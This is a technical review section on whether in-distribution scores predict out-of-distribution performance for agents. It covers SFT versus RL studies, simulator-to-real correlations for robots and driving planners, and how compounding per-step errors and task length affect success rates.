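Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, studied a similar question for language models. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example solutions, while reinforcement learning (RL) rewards it when its own solutions are correct. The team first trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with SFT, then continued from that checkpoint with either RL or more SFT, using equal compute for each.

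In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model must combine the values of four cards into an equation that equals 24. With 5, 4, 10 and 7, for example, one answer is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It was trained with compass directions such as "north" and tested with relative ones such as "left". The prompt always stated the current rules.

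The team also changed the pictures, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. The table gives OOD scores in percent. For the two changes of direction words, they measure the accuracy of single steps:

| Change | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text only | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card values, pictures | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Direction words, text only | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
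| Direction words, pictures | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Card colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

Scores under the training rules generally rose with both methods, although SFT couldn't match RL on the picture version of the card game. RL therefore raised both the training score and the outside score, while SFT mostly raised the training score and lowered the outside score. Each curve follows a single training run, so the curves don't show whether many different models would fall on the same line.

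Some of the gains are less impressive than the title suggests. After RL, the model still failed about 85% of card games under the new values. The percentages for new cities match 3, 14 and 2 routes out of 18, so that test may have included only 18 routes. The advantage of RL also depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback. In the text version of the card game, RL raised the model's OOD score by 6.0 points with ten attempts per problem but by only 0.5 with one.

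RL failed without initial SFT because the base model's answers were too disorganised to earn rewards. It also failed to restore OOD performance after too much SFT.

### Early checkpoints and fixed prompts

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, reproduced the advantage of RL but disagreed about its cause. They measured OOD accuracy throughout SFT and found that it peaked early, then fell while ID accuracy kept rising. RL recovered part of the loss but rarely beat the early peak. The same pattern appeared in Qwen-2.5 models after SFT on worked reasoning and RL on mathematics problems:

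| Model and checkpoint | ID average | OOD average |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, OOD peak during SFT | 59.7 | 55.3 |
| 7B, end of SFT | 62.5 | 51.1 |
| 7B, after RL | 62.9 | 54.6 |
| 3B, OOD peak during SFT | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| 3B, end of SFT | 51.0 | 42.0 |
| 3B, after RL | 50.8 | 43.6 |

On a plot, each model moves down and to the right during later SFT, then back up during RL, so a single rising line can't fit its path. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports a similar path, with some loss of ID accuracy as OOD accuracy recovers.

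The comparison favours SFT somewhat, because Jin and colleagues used OOD scores to find the best SFT checkpoint. Someone without OOD test data couldn't do that, and couldn't use ID loss instead, because it keeps improving past that checkpoint. In their main card-game experiment, RL helped only when it started from checkpoints that already solved roughly 40% to 80% of the training problems. Outside this range, the model's attempts were too uniformly wrong or right to provide a useful training signal.

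Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, traced much of the failure to prompts that never changed during training. They used GeneralPoints and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, they trained models with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then tested whether the models could follow prompts that renamed these commands.

In a "fake" version, the prompt gave new names but the game accepted only the old ones. The table shows success rates for the Qwen model, with averages over three sets of new names and three harder kinds of puzzle:

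| Training | ID | New names | Harder puzzles | Fake version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 39% | 93% |
| SFT, varied names | 91% | 88% | 32% | 0% |
| SFT, varied names and written reasoning | 100% | 98% | 57% | 0% |
| RL after brief SFT | 90% | 67% | 27% | 0% |

The model that scored 0% on new names could still solve the puzzles, but it used the old commands. Like the CoinRun agents, it had kept its skill despite the low score. The same problem could explain the 1.3% score in Chu and colleagues' navigation task, since a model that keeps answering "north" will be wrong whenever the task requires "left".

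Varying the names in training greatly raised the model's out-of-distribution score and barely changed its in-distribution score. It also made the test less of a shift, because the model had already trained on many random names. Varied names alone didn't help on harder puzzles.

Lin and colleagues' comparison with RL has some weaknesses. They chose which checkpoints to report by average score across the in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. Their Llama model solved only 43% of ordinary puzzles after RL, so it was a weak baseline. The examples of written reasoning came from a model that had itself been trained with RL.

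### The amount of SFT data

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that Chu and colleagues' SFT examples lacked long written reasoning. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included such reasoning and examined a different imbalance, which was that RL generated eight attempts at each mathematics problem while the usual SFT set contained only one correct solution to each.

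When SFT used about 39,000 correct attempts, the same number as RL, it came close to RL on reasoning tasks outside mathematics. Adding about 98,000 incorrect attempts, to match RL's total, made the two methods comparable. SFT did better than RL when 10% of its data came from a stronger model. The other 90% came from the model already trained with RL, so this result doesn't show that SFT could replace RL from the start.

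Differences in the general reasoning average may also be partly due to how models format their answers. In one SFT condition, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options. Random guessing would score much higher, so the scoring program probably failed to extract most of the answers.

Researchers now disagree more about when each method helps than about which one generalises. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes the benefit of SFT before RL as conditional, with some studies finding that it helps weak base models and harms strong ones.

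### Language agents in new environments

A renamed command is a small change compared with moving from an online shop to a household. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two Qwen2.5 models with RL in one of five text environments at a time and tested them in all five. The table shows the change in score, in points, in the training environment and on average in the other four:

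| Training environment | 3B, same | 3B, others | 7B, same | 7B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (online shopping) | 72.6 | 6.3 | 57.9 | 4.8 |
| SearchQA (answering with a search engine) | 18.1 | 4.7 | 14.9 | 5.9 |
| TextCraft (crafting items) | 59.4 | −0.7 | 47.3 | 6.7 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 78.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 3.1 |
| BabyAI (moving around a grid) | 24.7 | 1.4 | 21.8 | −3.2 |

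The average gain was 46 points in the training environment and 3.4 elsewhere. The paper doesn't report a correlation between the two gains, but it is only about 0.25 across these ten pairs, so the ID gain was a poor guide to the OOD gain. The direction of the effect could also change with model size. After training on BabyAI, the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4, while the 7B model's fell from 28.6 to 10.3.

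Training carried over much better to tasks of different difficulty within the same environment. When the 7B model trained only on easy WebShop tasks, its score rose from 44.1 to 88.1 on easy tasks and from 17.4 to 77.5 on hard ones. These scores seem to follow a rising trend, but two tests of one model aren't enough to establish that the trend is linear.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found a worse result for Llama-3.1-8B, whose scores in unseen environments fell as RL raised its score in the training environment. Those scores may have had more room to fall because the researchers first gave the model extra training so that it could do at least some tasks in every environment.

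Across their four environments, OOD scores held up better when the training environment had observations with more information and tasks that required more planning. Realism mattered less. Training on Sokoban prepared the model better for a simulated science laboratory than training on household tasks did, even though household tasks and the laboratory involve similar actions. Four environments are too few to establish a general rule, but the team also tested the first factor directly by adding small amounts of irrelevant text to the observations during training, which consistently improved OOD scores.

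In the Sonic experiments, by contrast, irrelevant details made agents worse on new levels, probably because the scoreboard changed as the agent made progress, so relying on it helped in training. Relying on random text doesn't help in training, and an agent has to learn to ignore it.

Neither study fully separates the effect of a new task from that of a new interface, because the available commands and the form of the observations change along with the environment. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) is better suited to separating them because it compares trained and untrained agents in the same environments under two interfaces.

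## Robot and driving policies scored in two settings

Xi and colleagues tested language agents in five environments, but they tested only two agents, which is too few to fit a trend. Plots from studies of robots and self-driving cars are more like the image plots. Researchers score several policies in two settings, such as a simulator and a real room, and plot one point per policy. They usually report the Pearson correlation $r$, whose square is the $R^2$ of a straight-line fit.

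The navigation policies below learned in a simulator, so a real room is OOD for them, while the robot-arm policies learned from real recordings, which makes the simulator OOD. The driving studies mostly change how researchers score a policy, so the two settings are not always an ID source and an OOD source. In all of these studies, changing only the test can create or destroy a strong correlation between scores in the two settings.

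### Nine navigation policies in a scanned room

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, trained nine policies in the Habitat simulator to steer a small wheeled robot to a given point. The policies differed in their sensors and in the simulator settings used for training. The team then scanned a laboratory room with cardboard obstacles in three layouts, imported the scans into Habitat, and ran every policy on the same routes in the real room and in simulation. Each policy made 45 real runs, and the 405 runs took about 40 hours of driving.

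Under the settings of a 2019 Habitat competition, simulated and real-world success rates had a correlation of only 0.18. All but one of the policies succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but their real-world success rates varied widely.

One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, as characters do in many video games, and the policies had learned to use this to cut corners. The real robot stopped when it touched something. Kadian and colleagues tried Habitat with and without sliding, at eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, and kept the combination with the highest correlation. It had no sliding and no movement error. The competition settings also had no movement error, so the two columns below differ only in sliding:

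| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success rate | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Correlation for SPL | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

A successful run has a higher SPL the closer its path is to the shortest one. One policy that used only a colour camera had an SPL of 0.69 in simulation with sliding, 0.42 in simulation without it, and 0.44 in the real runs. Both columns use the same policies and the same real runs.

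The final correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the team chose the settings using the same nine policies and room. But there is a clear physical reason to turn sliding off, and *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) adopted the change for later navigation experiments.

### Robot arms in SIMPLER

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on data from real robots. They tested six policies on one robot, three of which were the same model at different points in training. They ran each policy through 75 real-world trials of picking up a can, 60 of moving one object near another, and 54 of opening and closing drawers.

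The team compared three ways to predict real success. "Visual matching" puts a photograph of the real background behind the simulated objects and recolours the objects and the arm to match the real ones. "Variant aggregation" averages over simulated scenes with different lighting, backgrounds and table textures. The third method needs no simulator and measures how far a policy's actions are from those in recorded demonstrations. The table gives the correlations with real success:

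| Method | Can | Moving objects | Drawers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual matching | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Variant aggregation | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Error on recorded actions | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.31 |

The drawer column needs some caution. The paper's detailed results give 0.92 and 0.74 for the two simulated methods, which would raise the average for variant aggregation to 0.86 and shrink the advantage of visual matching. One of the six real drawer scores is an assumed zero, because operators stopped testing the least-trained policy after two trials in case it damaged the robot. The method based on recorded actions was also at a disadvantage because it used only 25 demonstrations from the training data.

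Pearson correlation treats a simulator as imperfect if it ranks every policy correctly but the points follow a curve. Li and colleagues therefore added a ranking measure, the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). If $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$ and $R_{S,i}$ is its simulated one, then

$$\text{violation}(i,j) = |R_i - R_j| \ \text{if the simulator reverses the order of } i \text{ and } j, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

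$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_j \, \text{violation}(i,j)$$

On the can task, visual matching put three of the six policies in the wrong order. Their real success rates were 92.0%, 90.7% and 85.3%, so their worst violations are 0.067, 0.054 and 0.067. The other three policies have none, so the MMRV, which is the average over all six, is 0.031. It would be much higher if the simulator had swapped a good policy with a useless one.

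Making only part of a scene realistic could make the ranking worse. In a test with three policies on the drawer tasks, MMRV was 0.087 in the unmodified simulator. It rose to 0.142 when the team matched the background and drawers but not the robot, and fell to 0.050 when they matched everything.

SIMPLER also predicted a weakness that nobody had tested on the real robot. In simulation, a policy called Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, while RT-1-X was less so. When the team covered the real arm in gift wrap, Octo-Base's score on the can task fell from 29% to 0%, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%.

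### Reconstructed scenes and learned world models

Building SIMPLER's scenes took some manual work, mostly on objects with moving parts such as cabinets, and the tasks mostly involved rigid objects. *PolaRiS* (2025) instead reconstructs scenes from scans using Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) extends this approach to soft objects and reports a strong correlation between simulated and real success. But a simulator that works for its developers' policies may work less well elsewhere. In *AutoEval* (2025), SIMPLER's scores matched human-run tests less closely than automated trials on a real robot did.

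Other groups replace the physics simulator with a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen after each action. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between world-model and real-robot scores, with 20 real trials per policy. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.99 across eight policies between its scores and those on RoboArena, a leaderboard of real robot tests. The correlation rose with the number of trials.

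*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.98 and an MMRV of 0.002 for its world model, HF-WM, across six policies with 90 sessions each. But HF-WM received each policy's whole sequence of actions, so the policy did not have to react to the generated video. If those actions came from the real sessions, as the matched design suggests, the result shows that HF-WM can predict the outcome of known actions, but not that it can replace real trials.

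A technical setting can also make a world model's scores stop correlating with the policies' real performance. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) compared several world models on three policies and 17 tasks. When the number of steps used to generate the video was cut to two, some of the world models ranked Octo above OpenVLA, reversing the two policies' real order, while others kept the right order.

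### How uncertain these correlations are

A correlation from a handful of policies can be far from the value that a larger set would give. Fisher's method gives an approximate confidence interval by converting $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Kadian and colleagues had $n = 9$ policies and a correlation of 0.844 for success after the change. This gives $z = 1.235$ with a standard error of $1/\sqrt{6} = 0.408$. The 95% interval for $z$ is $1.235 \pm 1.96 \times 0.408$, or 0.435 to 2.035. Converting back gives a correlation between 0.41 and 0.97. The same calculation for other results gives:

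| Result | Policies | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation success, sliding on | 9 | 0.18 | −0.55 to 0.75 |
| Navigation success, sliding off | 9 | 0.84 | 0.41 to 0.97 |
| SIMPLER visual matching, can task | 6 | 0.98 | 0.79 to 1.00 |
| HF-WM | 6 | 0.98 | 0.85 to 1.00 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | 0.99 | 0.94 to 1.00 |

The overlap between the two navigation intervals doesn't show that the improvement was due to chance, because both correlations use the same policies and the same real runs. Each correlation is still imprecise. With sliding on, for example, dropping one policy from Kadian and colleagues' table raises the SPL correlation from 0.60 to 0.79.

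The method gives no interval for three policies, because $n - 3$ is zero. Li and colleagues tested three policies on a second robot, with 24 real trials per task, and found a correlation of 1.00 for stacking blocks. One policy succeeded in 3 of its 24 real trials. The other two never succeeded in either setting, so their points coincide and all three points fall on a line.

The narrow intervals in the table also depend on including some very weak policies. On SIMPLER's can task, real success ranged from 13% to 92%. A developer would be choosing among the best policies, and for the top four, which all scored at least 76%, the correlation falls from 0.98 to 0.62.

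Running only a few real trials adds further error. For a policy with a true success rate of 70%, the 95% interval is about 13 points either way with 45 trials and 20 points with 20. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) used five real trials per task for each of three policies.

Some studies get more points by plotting every combination of policy and task, as *H2RBench* (2026) does with 16 pairs. This can produce a high correlation just because some tasks are hard in both settings. Suppose two policies succeed 80% and 90% of the time on an easy real-world task, and 10% and 20% of the time on a hard one. If a simulator swaps the two policies' scores on both tasks, the correlation over the four points is 0.96, even though the simulator ranks the policies in the wrong order on each task.

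A simulator can still be useful when the correlation is moderate. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) combines a small number of real trials with many simulated ones to estimate a policy's real success rate. In one experiment, this method needed over 25% fewer real trials than real testing alone to get an equally narrow confidence interval.

### Recorded driving and live driving

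Researchers often evaluate self-driving models by measuring how closely their output matches a recorded driver's, because this is much cheaper than letting the models drive. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, tested this method on 45 models that predict steering angles. For the driving test, they ran 25 trips per evaluation in the CARLA simulator and none on real roads.

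The team scored each model at several points in training and left out the worse half by recorded error. The table shows how strongly different recorded tests were related to live success, ignoring the sign:

| Recorded test | Correlation with live success |
|---|---|
| Front camera, squared error | 0.39 |
| Front camera, squared error, with disturbances to the recorded steering | 0.54 |
| Three cameras, squared error | 0.77 |
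| Front camera, absolute error | 0.61 |
| Front camera, choice of left, straight or right | 0.65 |

Better test data raised the correlation more than a better error measure did. The side cameras show the road roughly as it would look if the car had turned off course, and a model needs to handle such views because its errors accumulate as it drives. Leaving out half of the models probably lowered all of these correlations by narrowing the range of scores.

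Of two models with similar recorded errors, one crashed on every trip, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most trips. The version with the lowest squared error was the best driver in only 6 of 12 comparisons between versions of a model. This rose to 10 of 12 with an error measure that allows larger mistakes on sharper turns.

### NAVSIM and its successors

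A planned path can be safe even if the recorded driver did something else. *NAVSIM* (2024) therefore takes a planner's path for the next four seconds, simulates it among the recorded traffic, and scores the result:

$$\text{score} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC falls to zero or one half if the car causes a collision, and DAC falls to zero if it leaves the road. EP measures progress, TTC checks whether the car keeps a safe margin from a collision, and C measures comfort. The other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the car does.

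The team compared this score with scores from live driving in the nuPlan simulator for 37 rule-based and 114 learned planners. For all five types of planner, it correlated more closely with the live scores than nuPlan's older score, which measures distance from the recorded path. Shortening the live test from 15 seconds to 4 raised the correlation further for the same planners.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added a second stage:

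1. The planner plans four seconds of driving from a real recorded scene.
2. It plans again from about 12 artificial views of the same scene, which show where a car might be after those four seconds.
3. The second-stage score gives most weight to the views closest to where the first plan ended.
4. The final score is the product of the two stages' scores.

Across 83 planners, the two-stage score had a correlation of 0.89 with live nuPlan scores, compared with 0.83 for a single-stage score. Fisher's method gives a confidence interval of 0.83 to 0.93 for the two-stage correlation, much narrower than the interval for nine robot policies. Two-stage scoring needs 13 plans per scene, while the live simulation needs 80. Cao and colleagues ran no road trials with real vehicles and do not claim that the score correlates with performance there.

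The evidence is more limited when the live test comes from a different benchmark. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for eight methods with both a NAVSIM score and a live score from Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in CARLA. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90. For seven methods with an older measure, the distance from the recorded path, they report a correlation of −0.36 with the live score, though the scores in their table give about −0.14. A negative correlation is expected because a smaller distance is better, but both values are weak.

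SafeDrive had the best safety scores of the eight methods and ranked third on NAVSIM, but only fifth in live driving. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower rank to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving. This is doubtful, because they also say that the scoring rules used for this comparison leave slow driving out of the main score. The choice of rules has a large effect on scores. Another method, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.9 with the slow-driving penalties and 73.9 under the rules without them, a difference larger than its lead over SafeDrive.

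Whether the trend holds here also depends on which models are compared. Wang and colleagues cite work by a Waymo team in which error on recorded data and failures in live driving followed a power law as models of one design grew and trained on more data. The relation did not hold across different designs. Language models of different designs, by contrast, mostly fell on the same loss curve when they shared pretraining data.

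## Why acting over many steps changes the relation

In the driving studies, a model's error on recorded trips was often a poor predictor of how well it drove. A recording shows the road as a human drove it, but a model that drives affects what it sees next, unlike an image classifier, whose answer has no effect on the next picture. Agents also differ from classifiers because their errors accumulate, training on a few levels leaves uncertainty about new ones, and return has no natural scale. Each of these differences can weaken the relation between ID and OOD scores.

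### Each policy meets its own situations

The effect is easiest to see in imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a task has $T$ steps and the policy departs from the expert in a share $\epsilon$ of the situations the expert meets. If mistakes had no consequences, it would make about $T\epsilon$ of them per task. But a mistake can lead to situations that the expert never met, where the policy has learned nothing useful. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for such a policy therefore worsens with the square of the task's length:

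$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

Here $\pi$ is the learned policy, $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, and $J$ is the expected total cost of a task. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1.

Policies with the same score on the expert's recordings can make very different numbers of mistakes when they act. In an invented example, two policies each make mistakes in 0.1% of the expert's situations, averaged over 50 steps. The first policy makes all of these mistakes on the first step, in 5% of tasks, and then gets every later step in those tasks wrong too. It averages 2.5 wrong steps per task, which equals $T^2\epsilon$. The second makes all of its mistakes on the last step, also in 5% of tasks, and averages 0.05 wrong steps per task.

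The damage is smaller when mistakes are easy to recover from. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to. If one wrong action adds at most $u$ to the cost of the rest of the task, assuming the expert takes over afterwards, the policy's total cost over $T$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $uT\epsilon$. The paper's method, DAgger, lets the policy act, asks the expert what it should have done in each situation, and adds those answers to the training data.

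More recent theory gives better guarantees for plain copying. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed policies trained with the same logarithmic loss as language models. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the policy uses one network for every step, the upper bound on the shortfall for a given number of demonstrations grows only linearly with the task's length, or not at all if the total reward has a fixed range. The shortfall didn't grow with length in experiments on a simulated walking task and an Atari game. The theory assumes that the network can represent the expert exactly, and the results don't cover a change of environment after training.

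The main consequence for the linear trend is that agents plotted together don't share a pair of test distributions, whereas the correlation property compares every classifier on the same $D$ and $D'$. Two agents that start in the same room may soon see different things, and a shift can make what they see differ even more. The Gaussian model of the trend applies one shift to all classifiers, so it doesn't carry over directly to agents.

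### Small errors over 50 steps

Even if every agent met the same situations, a long task would magnify small differences in error rate. As an illustration, take a task with 50 steps that must all succeed, and suppose that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. An agent with error rate $\epsilon$ then succeeds with probability $(1-\epsilon)^{50}$. The next table shows what happens if a shift doubles every agent's error rate:

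| Error per step, ID | ID success | OOD success | Square of ID success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 78% | 61% | 61% |
| 1% | 61% | 36% | 37% |

OOD success is close to the square of ID success because doubling a small error rate has nearly the same effect as doing the task twice. More generally, if the shift multiplies every error rate by $m$, then

$$\text{OOD success} \approx (\text{ID success})^m$$

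This is a smooth curve, and on probit axes the three points in the table lie almost on a straight line with a slope of about 1.2, so accumulating errors alone don't break the linear trend.

The trend breaks down if the shift multiplies different agents' error rates by different amounts. Suppose two agents both make errors in 0.5% of steps and succeed in 78% of ID tasks. If the shift doubles one agent's error rate and quadruples the other's, their OOD success rates are 61% and 36%. On a single-step task, they would be 99% and 98%. The ceiling on accuracy explains only part of why the gap is larger on the multi-step task, since the gap also grows on the probit scale, from 0.27 for a single step to 0.61 for the full task.

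Researchers would need per-step error rates for many agents in two environments to measure how much the multiplier varies in practice. The available evidence is mostly about a simpler part of the example, the assumption that the error rate stays constant during a task.

### Success rates and task length

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has measured how often AI agents complete tasks of different lengths, mostly in software and research. It defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each of these human minutes. Its success rate on tasks of length $t$ would then be

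$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the length at which it succeeds half the time. Doubling the length squares the success rate, just as doubling the error rate did in the 50-step example. Ord found that this curve fitted the results for several agents about as well as METR's own, which has one more parameter.

The formula also predicts that an agent reaches 80% success on tasks about 0.32 times as long as those on which it reaches 50%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in those data, the lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 80% lengths were generally between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% lengths, while a constant rate predicts about a third.

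Hamilton (2026) then fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^{\kappa}}$$

With $\kappa = 1$ the failure rate is constant, and with $\kappa < 1$ it appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated $\kappa$ to be below 1 for every model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest models, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. With $\kappa = 0.6$, an agent that succeeds on 78% of tasks would succeed on 68% of tasks twice as long, compared with 61% under a constant rate.

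The shape of the curve is still uncertain. METR (2026) compared how well several curves predicted results on held-out groups of tasks, and the Weibull and most versions of METR's own curve did similarly well. Agents also sometimes fail very easy tasks, which a failure rate proportional to length wouldn't predict.

A curve that flattens out doesn't show that agents become more reliable during a task, because some tasks may simply be harder per minute than others. Suppose that half of all tasks are of an easy kind, on which an agent's success rate halves every four hours, and half are of a hard kind, on which it halves every 15 minutes:

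| Task length | Easy kind | Hard kind | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 30 minutes | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 60 minutes | 84% | 6% | 45% |

Each kind of task has a constant failure rate per step, and doubling the length of the tasks lowers the average success rate from 73% to 58%. If all the tasks had the same failure rate, the average would fall to 53%, the square of 73%. A shift that doubled every error rate would have the same effect as doubling the length, so the relation between ID and OOD success depends on the mix of tasks as well as on the agents.

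In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that a single success rate for each task length can't distinguish between these explanations, and shows how repeated runs can help. If the failure rate is constant within each task, the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed should equal the success rate on tasks twice as long. The invented mix meets this condition, since two runs of a 15-minute task both succeed 58% of the time, which is also the average success rate on 30-minute tasks.

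In METR's data, Zhao found no model with clear evidence that its failure rate falls as a task goes on. In the older data release, the results suggested a rising rate for all five of the strongest models. In the newer release, they suggested a rising rate for three of the five models that allowed the most careful comparison, which uses only runs from different batches. With all pairs of runs but only tasks that people had been timed on, they suggested a rising rate for none of the ten strongest models. The method assumes that runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty doesn't change with task length. Even a rising rate could just mean that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people.

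### Models that read their own mistakes

A more direct test tracks the error rate within one task. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, so almost any failure is a mistake in execution.

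All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within the first 15 turns more than half the time. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this. But accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so the error rate was not constant.

To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, which suggests that long inputs cause some of the decline. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. Long inputs reduced accuracy less in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

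This effect, which the paper calls self-conditioning, is an example of a policy creating its own test distribution. It matters when a task gives partial credit or lets the model repair its mistakes. Two models with slightly different error rates could then perform very differently, because the weaker one soon has more of its own errors in its context. The effect wouldn't change the 50-step example, where the first error ruins the task.

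Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering showed no self-conditioning, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They didn't refer back to those answers in their reasoning, and removing old turns from the input also helped models that don't reason first. A plot that mixes reasoning models with others could therefore contain two groups whose errors build up differently.

### Not knowing which level it is

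Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe a problem that remains even if training works perfectly. In their example, a robot must find the otters in a zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map. After enough practice in a few zoos, it can read their maps without error, so the policy that does best in training relies on the map. If the robot reads only 80% of new maps correctly, it would do better in new zoos by looking through the windows.

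The map contains everything the robot needs, but the robot doesn't know how to read every map. From its point of view, part of the new zoo is hidden. Decision theorists call a problem with hidden information a partially observed Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this version an epistemic POMDP, because the information is hidden only by the agent's lack of knowledge. If $\mathcal{D}$ is what the agent has learned from its training levels and $\mathcal{M}$ is an environment that could have produced them, the policy to look for is the one that maximises

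$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}}\big[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}\big]$$

where $J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)$ now stands for the policy's return in $\mathcal{M}$. This is an average over all the environments that the agent can't rule out. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead maximises return on the training levels, and Ghosh and colleagues prove that the resulting policy can be arbitrarily worse on new ones.

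One experiment used a task close to image classification. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it gets it right, losing one point for each wrong guess. An agent trained in the usual way always gives the same answer to the same picture, so if its first guess is wrong, it repeats that guess indefinitely. Agents that guessed at random after a wrong first guess, or tried the remaining labels one by one, had the same training score and did better on new pictures.

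Suppose there are ten labels, the first guess is right for 90% of new pictures, and an episode ends after 50 guesses. On average, the stubborn agent loses 5 points, the agent that switches to random guesses loses about 1, and the agent that eliminates labels loses at most 0.9. All three lose nothing on the training pictures, so they form a vertical line on a plot with training return on the horizontal axis and return on new pictures on the vertical axis. They would be identical as classifiers, which get only one guess per picture.

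To get closer to the ideal policy, the team trained four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalised each for disagreeing with a combination of all four. The combined policy did better than PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. When both methods trained on only 50 mazes, PPO's return on new mazes fell during training and ended below that of the untrained policy.

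This argument mainly explains why training return poorly predicts return on new levels. It is less relevant to the relation between ID and OOD scores, since both come from levels the agent hasn't trained on. An agent that hedges against uncertainty would probably do better on both.

### Returns have no natural scale

Return doesn't always fit on a probit axis, because it can be negative, as some Procgen scores were, and often has no fixed upper limit. It also depends on the rules of the episode. If the guessing game ended after 500 guesses instead of 50, the stubborn agent would lose 50 points on average instead of 5, even though it would recognise clothes just as well.

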